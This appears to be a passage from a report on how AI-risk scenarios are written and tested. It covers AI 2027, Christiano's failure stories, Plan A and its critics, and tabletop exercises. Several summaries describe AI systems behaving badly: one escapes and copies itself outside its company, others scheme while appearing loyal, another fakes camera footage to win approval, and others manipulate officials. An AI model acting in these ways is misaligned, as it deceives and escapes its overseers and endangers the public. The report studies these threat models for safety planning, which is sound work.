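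Separate supplements defend the main assumptions: when AI will outdo human coders, how fast progress goes after that, how much computing power each side has, how well companies can protect their models, and what goals the models might have. The first supplement starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of coding task AI could handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and has doubled about every four months since. If that trend keeps accelerating, by March 2027 AI systems will be able to do, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years.

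For the period after March 2027, the group estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then adjusted for the help they would have from AI. For example, a step that would take human researchers ten years takes about ten weeks if AI makes research fifty times faster. Someone who finds the dates absurd can look up both estimates and decide which one to dispute.

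AI 2027's title misled many people. According to its *Footnotes*, the story is set at roughly the group's mode, the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years and "never". Her mode is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she thinks it 70% likely that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. The group first explained this in a footnote and later moved the explanation to the foreword. A story written around a most likely year would be less likely to mislead readers if it gave both the mode and the median on the first page.

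The same method makes a premise easy to revise. By early 2026 several American companies were close together, which didn't fit a story with one dominant developer. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind.

### Other routes to the same end

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told two failure stories that he thought were more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, a police force wants less crime but can only train its systems on reported crime and citizens' sense of security. The systems eventually improve those numbers by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. The same happens in companies and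 governments until people can no longer steer society towards what they actually want.

In the decisive step, people keep handing over decisions after the measurements have started to mislead them. This happens gradually over many years, so no scene corresponds to the committee's vote. A reader who expects institutions to notice and replace bad measurements, as they sometimes do now, will stop believing the story but won't be able to name the date when it became implausible.

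In Christiano's second story, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and they behave well under test because that is a good way to gain it. These systems spread through the economy and mostly do their jobs. Then a shock such as a war or a large cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, and the disruption makes others fail. The decisive step is this cascade, which happens when people can no longer run things without the machines. Kokotajlo liked Christiano's stories but wanted more detail, since they give no dates, durations or numbers.

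Andrew Critch wanted a story in which no single person or machine causes the failure. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies adopt software that takes over management. The most automated companies outcompete the rest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they can supply themselves with materials, machines and power without human-run businesses, and their production uses up resources that people need to survive.

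The decisive step in Critch's story is that governments fail to restrain all of the companies before their network can do without people. One company's refusal to automate would not change the outcome, because another would take its place. Critch still has to explain why a company would exhaust the drinking water of its own shareholders. Either its software no longer does what the owners want, or competition ruins any company that holds back. Readers may find one explanation much easier to believe than the other.

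Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a faster story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company, Galvanic, builds a model called Sable and has it work on hard mathematics problems with enormous computing power. Sable reasons in a form that people can't easily read, and it finds ways to keep its aims intact through further training. After Galvanic puts it to work, Sable copies itself to computers outside the company, acquires money and human helpers, and later releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI labour. The escape is the decisive step, because Galvanic could have turned Sable off before then, but nobody knows about the copy outside the company.

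Kokotajlo and colleagues considered having Agent-4 escape too, but decided against it. Somebody would probably notice the escape eventually, and a system that appears loyal can expect its makers to keep giving it more power anyway. The writers add that they could be wrong, for instance if designing a loyal successor proves too difficult. So even writers who agree that a misaligned AI would end up killing everyone can disagree about its first important move. The disagreement matters because better data centre security might stop Sable but would do little about Agent-4, which does its damage through the research it is allowed to do inside the company.

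### Stories that only have to be possible

Christiano also uses failure stories for the narrower purpose of testing AI training methods, as he explains in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a method, then looks for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects or repairs the method and looks again. His standard, that a proposal have no plausible story of failure, is far more demanding than that of scenario scrutiny, which requires only one plausible story in which a proposal works.

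In one of Christiano's examples, an AI sees the world through cameras and predicts what they would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and feeds them fake footage. It chooses this plan because the footage looks better than any real future. Christiano rejects the method as soon as he sees no contradiction between this story and anything he knows about the real world. He thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but he would reject the method even without that judgement.

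That is Christiano's whole test of plausibility, and while strange stories can pass it, some fail. In another of his examples, the AI is allowed to use only models of the world that people can understand, to stop it from relying on predictions nobody can check. Christiano imagined an AI that meets this condition by simulating individual atoms and reading off what the cameras will record, without ever representing anything people care about. When he filled in the details, the story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But a cruder model, built from concepts unfamiliar to people, caused the same trouble without the contradiction, so the method still failed.

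When a story contradicts an assumption about the world that seems safe, Christiano writes the assumption down and discards every story that violates it. He ends up with a list of what has to be true for the training method to work, which is useful even to someone who finds the stories absurd.

Christiano sets probability aside because he wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. It is also quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice. One objection is that no method could pass this test. Christiano put the chance of finding one that seems to pass at 25–50%, largely on intuition. He expected a failed search to at least identify simple cases where misalignment looks inevitable. Others object that real networks don't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of physics. He answers that a method that fails on simple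 reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning.

This standard is sensible for research that can take years, but not for a company that has to choose between two imperfect methods next month, because the company needs to know which failure is less likely. A story that passes Christiano's test also doesn't show that catastrophe is probable. Two people can agree that the camera story is possible while one gives it a 60% chance and the other 0.1%, and the story won't show them why their estimates differ.

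### Common faults

The vaguest sentence in a failure story is often the one the ending depends on. In the invented story it is the last: "In 2031 the copies lock their operators out, and nobody can get back in." Locked out of what? Data centres have power switches. A better version might read:

> On 4 May 2031 the copies cancel every human login at the company's fourteen data centres. The chief executive orders staff to cut the power, and at eleven sites they do. The copies at the other three also direct the army's fuel deliveries. The general responsible forbids a shutdown there because two divisions overseas would run out of fuel within a week, and deliveries are still arriving on time.

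Readers can now object that the army would keep a manual backup, or that no general would take that risk. Writers usually need to spell out "takes over", "escapes", "outmanoeuvres" and "gains control" in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues observe that their project would have lost much of its value if they had merely asserted that a superior intelligence finds a way to win. To explain "China steals Agent-2", an appendix describes an insider's credentials and 25 servers that each leak 4% of the file, all within two hours, which is specific enough for a security specialist to check.

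In AI 2027, Agent-5 persuades officials as a corporate lobbyist would, only much better, by telling them things that many of them already want to believe. The scenario takes this approach to avoid relying on the claim that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, which many readers would reject on sight.

Another common fault is an actor who does nothing. A writer can check for this by writing one line on what each actor did in every period. Some blanks are fine if the story explains them. In *AI 2027*, Britain doesn't react to Agent-3 because OpenBrain had promised to share models before deployment, and defined deployment to exclude use inside the company. The trailing American companies do call for regulation in July 2027, but the President already backs OpenBrain. Congress and the courts get less attention. *AI 2027* says in a note that they are too slow, too divided or deferential,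 and too poorly informed to stop the company, which is a weak explanation for the many readers who would expect them to try.

The contest entries that Kokotajlo described to Sun read as if the writers had chosen the ending first. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. A subtler sign of a story written this way is that every accident favours the same outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought Agent-4 might well have got away with its scheming, but they had OpenBrain catch it. This makes the race ending more informative, because humans lose control even after a lucky discovery.

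Writing forwards can't remove the writers' own expectations. People who already fear misaligned AI will find a draft that ends in catastrophe more natural than one that doesn't, and each time they start over, they have another chance to make the story fit. This does little harm when the goal is to find disagreements, because the point is to get those expectations onto paper. If a writer wants to describe a failure but the story keeps ending well, it is more honest to change an early assumption and tell readers which one than to make a character act foolishly near the end.

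## Writing a success story

A failure story needs only one believable route to disaster, but the writer of a success story has to block every route that readers take seriously, and different readers worry about different routes. Suppose the company in the invented story withdraws its lying model in February 2029. The writer still has to deal with the rival, and with thieves who might copy the withdrawn model. If the government halts both companies, some readers will then worry about laboratories abroad, and others about what the government does with its new power. The writer also has to resolve all this again for the stronger models of 2030.

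This makes success stories harder to write but more revealing. A writer shows which dangers she believes in by choosing which ones to prevent, and every remedy is a claim that somebody can dispute. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for instance, prevents an AI takeover but leaves a small committee in control of the AI, so it will look like a success mainly to readers who worry more about the AI than about the committee.

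A writer who can't produce a good success story hasn't shown that success is unlikely. People get through many crises without a plan that would have satisfied critics beforehand, and a failure story also depends on people missing many chances to prevent the failure. Writers disagree about how hard these scenarios are to write. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that its writers kept having good ideas that turned out to contradict some other part of their scenario. Both can be right, since it is easy to make a story reach a chosen outcome if nobody checks whether its parts are consistent.

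### Five kinds of success

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, observed that researchers who said they wanted "safe" AI often meant different things by it. He suggested asking them for their success stories, meaning scenarios in which their research contributes to a good outcome, and compared five he had heard.

| Story | What the AI does | Lead it needs over rival AIs | Strong global coordination |
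|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | Large | Not needed |
| Pivotal Tool | Performs one decisive task, then waits for instructions | Large | Not needed |
| Corrigible Contender | Serves its users' short-term wishes and competes with other AIs | None, but it must keep up | Not needed |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Cures diseases and solves similar problems while researchers work on safety | None | Needed |
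| Research Assistant | Helps one project with its research, so that its lead grows | Small at first | Not needed |

("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction, and a singleton is a single agent with no serious rivals.)

Dai also compared how autonomous the AI is, how hard the safety problems are, whether the AI can be less capable for the sake of safety, how many people have access to it, and how much depends on "human safety", by which he meant roughly whether people would use the AI well. Even well-meaning people might not, because an AI could give them power faster than their moral judgement develops, or offer them mistaken but extremely persuasive moral arguments.

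Anyone who prefers one of these stories has to accept several claims about the world. The Pivotal Tool requires that one group gets far ahead of everyone else, uses its AI to, for example, disable all rival projects, and then behaves well while controlling the most powerful AI on Earth. The AI researcher David Krueger, who pictured careful and competent developers, objected that this story depends little on human safety. Dai answered that Krueger was judging how likely people are to misbehave, not how much the story depends on their behaving well. The Sovereign Singleton depends less on its users, but its makers have to specify human values correctly before releasing it.

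The Corrigible Contender needs neither a lead nor a treaty. But it has to compete with AIs whose makers skipped the safety work, so its supporters are betting that making an AI safe barely reduces its performance. Supporters of the Quality-of-Life Improver can accept a weaker AI because they are betting that governments will coordinate. Dai credited the idea for that story to the researcher Rohin Shah, who said he had left the question of coordination open. Shah thought the world may not need strong coordination if safe AIs turn out to be just as competitive. Two people can therefore tell nearly the same story and still disagree about how much performance an AI loses by being made safe.

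The speed of takeoff matters too. In a slow takeoff, probably nobody gets the lead that a Singleton or a Pivotal Tool needs. In a fast takeoff, a Contender that falls slightly behind may never catch up.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Dai's stories are a few sentences each and say almost nothing about how the world reaches a good outcome. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four others, describes a route to one. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo listed the dangers the plan tries to address, in order of priority: losing control of AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons.

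| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a modest transparency law, and the race goes on |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, and all new training pauses |
| January 2030 | Training resumes under joint rules |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year |
| About 2035 | AIs match top human professionals in nearly every field, and governments hold them at about that level |
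| 2040 | People hand some powers to aligned AIs, which then build superintelligence |

Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at everything and is faster and cheaper. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). China accepts because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither side trusts the other, so the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then use sales records to trace existing chips. The writers estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. All these chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect, with monitoring technology that Alexander thinks would take one or two years to get ready.

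Some of the data centres only run finished models for customers. Slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training, and customers' conversations stay as private as they are now. Companies do their research and training in other data centres, and must publish their algorithms and nearly everything else they do there. They keep the finished models closed, because a terrorist or a secret project could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

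According to Kokotajlo, publishing so much lets outsiders check whether companies follow the rules and lets scientists study why a model misbehaved. It also lets companies in other countries catch up, so one president or chief executive can't end up controlling all the advanced AI. The writers also see an advantage in reducing the reward for inventing better algorithms, since nobody can take back an algorithm once it is known. They want most progress to come from adding chips, which people can count and destroy.

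The deal also includes a way to destroy the new chips, called mutually assured compute destruction ("compute" means computing power). The US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's army could easily seize them. Each government has access to kill switches. If the deal collapses, each side destroys its own new chips before the other can take them, and both are left with roughly what they had in 2029.

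During the early 2030s the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability, stopping at about the level of the best human experts. They put millions or billions of these AIs to work on alignment and much else. The AIs may not be fully trustworthy at this point, so guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, AIs from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour, and the outside connection is so slow that copying a model over it would take decades. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

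In Plan A, once the alignment work has succeeded, the AIs get the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy. In Dai's terms, the plan starts with Quality-of-Life Improvers and Research Assistants under strong coordination and ends by giving the AIs a small part of a Sovereign's job.

### Why not another plan?

The candidates in the 2028 election argue over five options:

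- **Plan D:** race ahead as fast as possible.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months for safety, while staying ahead of China. Kokotajlo put the American lead at about six months.
- **Plan B:** slow down and also hold China back, by anything from strict export controls to sabotage or missile strikes.
- **Plan A:** agree with China on a slow, verified increase in capability.
- **Plan S:** shut down the development of more capable AI.

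Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after an incident in July 2026 in which AI systems broke out of their test environments. He cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He still thinks the world is much more likely to do something other than Plan A.

The writers found it hardest to choose between A and S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes their test. They would favour S if a deal with China were stable and more capable AIs would either do little for safety research or add more danger than help. They would favour A if the deal were unstable and more capable AIs were both safe and useful. They recommend A, and think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

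Alexander gives other reasons for not going slower. A government that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might build a superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until a small laboratory could train a dangerous model, and then no inspection system would work. A reader who doesn't believe in the hidden chips, or thinks treaties last, has less reason to prefer A.

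### What the writers recommend and what they predict

AI Futures Project recommends only the adoption of Plan A and presents the effects that follow as predictions. Alexander describes the rule behind this, which is that the US makes only good decisions while everyone else acts naturally, and even tries to thwart the US when that would benefit them. So if China would turn the offer down in reality, the scenario contains a mistake.

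The rule is harder to apply after 2029. The deal survives only if later presidents keep to it and voters go along with years of upheaval. The writers expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly, but assume that Washington resists them. They explain the political will by having trustworthy AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, a part of the story that Alexander himself calls a "pleasant fantasy". Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which events they should aim for and which the writers included for realism. The writers admit they would have liked to do better, and published a supplement, *Plan A Assumptions*, partly for this reason.

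The supplement is useful for finding disagreements because it gives conditions under which a piece of the plan would be a mistake. In it, Larsen defends building many new data centres during the slowdown only if rapid scaling has big advantages, verification is reliable, and compute destruction is reliable. A critic can turn these conditions into questions:

1. Could a secret project with about 1% of the world's chips build superintelligence before 2040?
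2. Would American inspectors notice a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre within a day?
3. If they did, would the president order the destruction of China's data centres, knowing that China would destroy America's?

Someone who answers "no" to any of these has a reason to oppose the new data centres, but might still want a deal.

It also helps to know which details the writers would give up. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) says that the restart in January 2030 could come later without harming the plan, but that governments must eventually agree on whether they can prevent the theft of models. In a discussion after publication, one of the writers said that a weaker form of transparency would be consistent with Plan A, so a critic who rejects full publication hasn't yet rejected a step the plan depends on.

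### Where critics stop believing the story

Many critics reject the story's starting point. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who sees a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he would side with the detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to the writers if he were confident that superintelligence is coming in 2030. He doesn't know which is true, and suggests that both camps agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored earlier red lines.

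Rejecting the economics is less serious. Krier doesn't believe the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, and he thinks the writers move too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that companies can legally and reliably use. If he is right, governments would have less money to share out, but they could still have good reasons for the deal.

**The agreement with China.** Ngo thinks the story reinforces a harmful idea of a race with China, when no country can win a race by building an AI it can't control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal, because serious American regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier. Others doubt that China would accept the deal. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who expects China to insist on equality and the US to refuse. A reader of AI Futures Project's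 announcement argues that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands, as it does in the story.

**Open research.** Commenting on AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement, one reader argued that published research will probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware. He would restrict what researchers may tell each other. Another reader pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would then both have the algorithm and could use it secretly. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The first reader wants to delay superintelligence by almost any means, so better-informed debate matters less to him.

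**Settling disputes.** In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and the world has to decide whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying the data centres. One of the writers replied that they had debated how much structure to include and thought a loose arrangement was best, but would welcome a better one. That is a fair answer for a first draft, but a government would want to know the procedure before signing.

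Tom Davidson accepts that AI progress has to slow down at some point, but he thinks the new data centres built under this deal make its collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), he compares the new chips to firewood piled in a city that is trying to keep out a fire. Under the deal, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments hold back the algorithms. If the deal breaks down, somebody can use all those chips for automated AI research.

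Davidson assumes that ten times the computing power makes such research about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase then makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times. The result depends a good deal on this assumption, and the writers have given different figures for it. The table shows the new length of a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted one year.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 | Source of the speed-up |
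|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41 days | 4.5 days | Kokotajlo on Lawfare |
| 5× | 15 days | 14 hours | Forethought |
| 6× | 10 days | 7 hours | AI Futures Project |

These times are probably too short, especially for 2040. As a reader commented on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an experiment that takes a week still takes a week when the researchers have more chips. But Davidson's argument would still hold if takeoff took two months, since even that would leave governments little time.

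The plan relies on compute destruction to protect against this. Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect cheating fast enough, but he worries most that the other side wouldn't respond to it. Under nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't strike because its rival would strike back. By the same logic, China wouldn't destroy American data centres, because it would then lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, so both countries would lose most of their economies. China could decide to join the race instead.

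Kokotajlo calls compute destruction a fail-safe and says Plan A could do without it, but would be riskier. He expects frightened governments to fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and wants to give them a way to do it that is less likely to start a world war. This doesn't really answer Davidson, who doubts that governments would attack at all.

Davidson leans towards the reverse approach, in which governments stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. They could add chips later, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects, and that smaller models may need to reason in a form people can't read. A version of the plan that limits computing power is now one of the scenarios AI Futures Project would like someone to write.

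**Alignment research by AIs.** Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who use AIs for alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to give up on anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in trying, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

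**Government power.** Krier argues that the inspection system can catch countries that cheat but does little to stop a government from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already look into data centres and block the release of models, and that under Plan A the public could see what the government sees. The point about transparency is fair, but existing powers are hard to use, as a reader of the response pointed out, because a government uses up political support and may lose in court. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism, but says he would change his mind given evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs that might plausibly want to do harm.

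### Success with little preparation

Krier thinks that societies should muddle through by trial and error, as they usually have, and take special precautions against only a few risks, such as engineered pandemics. The writers reply that Plan A gives people ten more years for trial and error. Krier hasn't written a story of how muddling through would work, so readers can't see which events he is counting on.

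Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sketched such a story in *Success without dignity* (2023). He assumed that the groups worried about misaligned AI gain essentially no size or influence, and that they make no very surprising discoveries. Things could still go well:

1. AIs of roughly human level turn out to be fairly easy to align, so companies manage it with simple and cheap methods.
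2. Aligned AIs soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and they help people to find and contain the others.
3. The aligned AIs also do the research needed to keep stronger systems aligned.

Karnofsky's title is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity was so likely to fail that it should aim to die with more dignity. Karnofsky argued only that luck might be enough for success, and that extra effort would therefore improve the odds. He did not predict success. He thought aligning human-level AI might be easy or fiendishly hard, and acknowledged that critics could easily name ways for his story to fail.

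Karnofsky's story and Plan A both rely on AIs of about human level to help align their successors, so Soares's objection applies to both. Kokotajlo objects to the first step of a story like Karnofsky's because he doesn't think today's AIs are aligned, and each generation would have to align the next faster than the last did. Plan A allows for AIs that aren't fully aligned, and provides guards and several years to work on the problem. Karnofsky's story has neither a treaty nor much time, so the first aligned AIs have to be good enough.

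In the invented story, the company trains away the lies it can detect and keeps its model running. The success Karnofsky describes could still happen if the retraining fixes the model, or if other companies' models turn out to be honest and can keep this one in check. Someone who thinks either is likely has less reason to want a treaty with China. If they instead expect the model to get better at hiding its lies, they will want the rival to stop too, and will have to explain who would make it stop.

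## Testing a draft by criticism and role-play

A draft mostly contains what its writers already expected. Other people can comment on what they find implausible, which takes them an hour or two. Having someone with a plan write out, event by event, how it would work takes longer. The most demanding test is to have a dozen people in a room play the companies, governments and AI systems in the story.

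### Rounds of comments

Participants in the AI Vignettes Project wrote a draft, asked others how realistic it was, revised it, and repeated the last two steps "until realism critiques subside", in AI Impacts' words. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which announced one of the project's workshops, gives two sample criticisms. In one, a reader asks whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story. In the other, a reader asks the writer to say more about why and how twenty nations promise each other not to build AI agents. Both readers pick out a particular event and ask for a missing cause, so the writer can act on their criticism. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views, and those who didn't want to write could just criticise.

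AI Impacts ran only two workshops, including one held online over two days in June 2021. The workshops produced a small collection of vignettes and the first version of *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo thinks he wrote in a couple of hours.

Some participants took the task for a fiction contest, and their drafts are hard to test in this way. Kokotajlo says in *forecasts vs. fiction* that most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point. A critic who asks whether an event would really happen is therefore applying a standard the writer never tried to meet. Organisers could probably prevent most of this misunderstanding by handing out a page with dates down the side and the first entry filled in.

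A vignette that a reader posted under the workshop announcement illustrates what critics can question in a draft. In it, AI becomes very good at producing persuasive ideologies, which take over universities and research institutes. Small civil wars follow, and society struggles to make chips as good as before. People lose the technique for generating ideologies and slowly become immune to the ones already in circulation. The story has causes and effects but no dates, places or named actors. A critic could ask why research institutes in every country succumb at about the same time. If some countries escaped, they would presumably go on building AI, and the story would end differently. The ending therefore depends on a step that the writer covered in only a sentence or two.

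It is risky to stop revising when the objections subside. Readers may stop objecting because the story has improved, but also because they are tired or because the writer has replaced a disputable claim with a vague one. Revising until nobody objects can also erase the disagreement that the story was supposed to find. In the invented story from the start of this report, the 1% reader objects that customers and the government would make the company withdraw its lying model. If the writer revises until she is satisfied, he will end up describing the future she expects instead of the one he expects.

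The writer should change the draft when a comment persuades him, such as when a reader corrects a fact or notices a missing actor. If he has considered an objection to an event and still expects it to happen, he should keep the event and record the objection next to it, with the reader's name and what she expects instead. After a few rounds of comments, these notes may be more useful than the story.

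Reviewers can't tell writers what nobody knows. The *AI 2027* team consulted congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks about American politics. Kokotajlo recalls that nobody knew who would win the 2028 election, so the team used their best guess, and they don't want readers to make much of it. He also thinks an earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, which didn't happen.

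### Scenario scrutiny

People who comment on a story react to the events the writer chose to include. Scenario scrutiny, which AI Futures Project proposed in October 2025, requires more work from the person with a plan, who has to write a story in which the plan works. The group wants the writer to check after each event whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor hasn't, the story should explain why.

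The group lists six weaknesses that this should expose, each with a deliberately simplified example.

| Weakness | Proposal | What the writer has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights (appeals to values nobody opposes) | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | What anybody would actually do |
| Bad analogies | Retrain displaced workers, as after earlier automation | Which jobs remain if AI can soon do the new ones too |
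| Uninterrogated consequences | Beat China to AGI | What the winner does with its lead |
| Unfollowed incentives | An international agreement on AI safety | Why countries that were racing don't look for a way out |
| Inconsistencies | A pause before AI outdoes human programmers | How each side checks on the other |
| Missing what's important | Make developers liable for harm | How this helps when a possibly misaligned AI is two months ahead of a rival |

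AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on beating China. Gwern supposes that the United States gets AGI a year before China and asks what it would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access to its AI, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. People who agree that America should win the race may disagree completely about this, and they are unlikely to find out if they discuss only the race.

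The pause example is a mistake the group made while drafting *AI 2040*. The problem appeared at the agreement, but the writers had to fix it earlier in the story, by adding a crash programme for verification. A reader who only marks implausible sentences could easily miss this kind of fault, because the agreement and the state of verification technology may each look believable on their own.

The test of the retraining proposal is less conclusive. AI Futures Project tests it in a future where AI automates all knowledge work and then perhaps solves robotics, and retraining looks hopeless there. Someone who expects AI to replace some tasks slowly has no reason to give up the proposal. But the two sides now know that they disagree about the future of robotics rather than the merits of retraining.

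Most policies aim only to help a little, so it is unfair to expect each one to prevent a catastrophe. The group suggests adding such a policy to one's default story. If the ending stays the same, the writer should look for a story in which the policy does matter, then ask how likely that story is and how much he had to change the default story to reach it. He can also test his assumptions by asking what would happen if, for example, alignment were much harder than he expects or the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator.

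The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing scenarios has several drawbacks. A scenario draws readers into arguments about details and takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy policymaker. Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. They can also become attached to one scenario, partly because a story that is easy to imagine seems more likely. The group recommends getting outside reviewers, writing several scenarios, and looking for policies that would work in many of them. It also thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

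A reader objected that governments don't follow their incentives. He cited President Trump's tariffs and incoherent export controls, and thought that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy without changing either country's interests. AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium and uses the idea only as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor goes against its own incentives, that counts against the plan, but the writer may still argue that a president will probably act irrationally in the way the plan requires. This is a good answer for someone testing a plan, but it is less useful to someone writing a prediction, who has to decide whether to include an event like the insult.

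Another reader pointed out that scenarios contain unstated assumptions about who has authority to decide, who can overrule whom, and who complies without enforcement. In the invented story, the testers want to withdraw the model, but the text doesn't specify who could order the withdrawal. A writer can overlook this gap for several drafts, but someone playing the head of testing will probably ask about it within ten minutes.

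### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play out a scenario in the roles of companies, governments and AI systems. A facilitator describes the situation and assigns the roles, and the players confer, bargain and announce their actions. The facilitator then decides the results, sometimes with dice, and moves the scenario forward in time. AI Futures Project likes the format because each player pursues the goals of one role, so the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium. A writer working alone has to keep track of every role's goals at once.

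Formats differ a good deal in how much players can change. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, leaves the future fairly open. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described an early version after 30 sessions. They hoped it would educate players and identify critical decision points and gaps in research. The AI Futures Project fixes the speed of AI progress and lets players decide most of the rest. RAND writes the events in advance and asks players how the government should respond.

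| Exercise | Sessions | Players | What the organisers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 from September 2020 to July 2024 | Usually four teams, for governments and AI companies | Which technologies lead to which |
| AI Futures Project | About 35 by 2025 | About a dozen in one session, one of them as the AI | The pace of AI progress |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 4 in 2025 | 10 to 16, as senior American officials | The events of both turns |

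A full game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the teams typically represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each turn, the teams choose their actions, some of them in secret, and move along a "tech tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. Dice settle uncertain results.

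*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve patterns that recurred in almost 200 hours of play. Races tended to destabilise the world, cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. No team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. Axios adds that teams that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leading team from deploying a radically transformative AI, and that the game's developers have become more concerned about this. Misinformation and bias cause problems long before anyone has very powerful AI.

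The endings varied widely, so the patterns are mainly about how people behave during the games. They also rely heavily on the facilitators' memories, because the organisers have written forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Anyone planning a similar series should record at least the starting conditions, each team's actions, the facilitator's rulings and the ending of each game.

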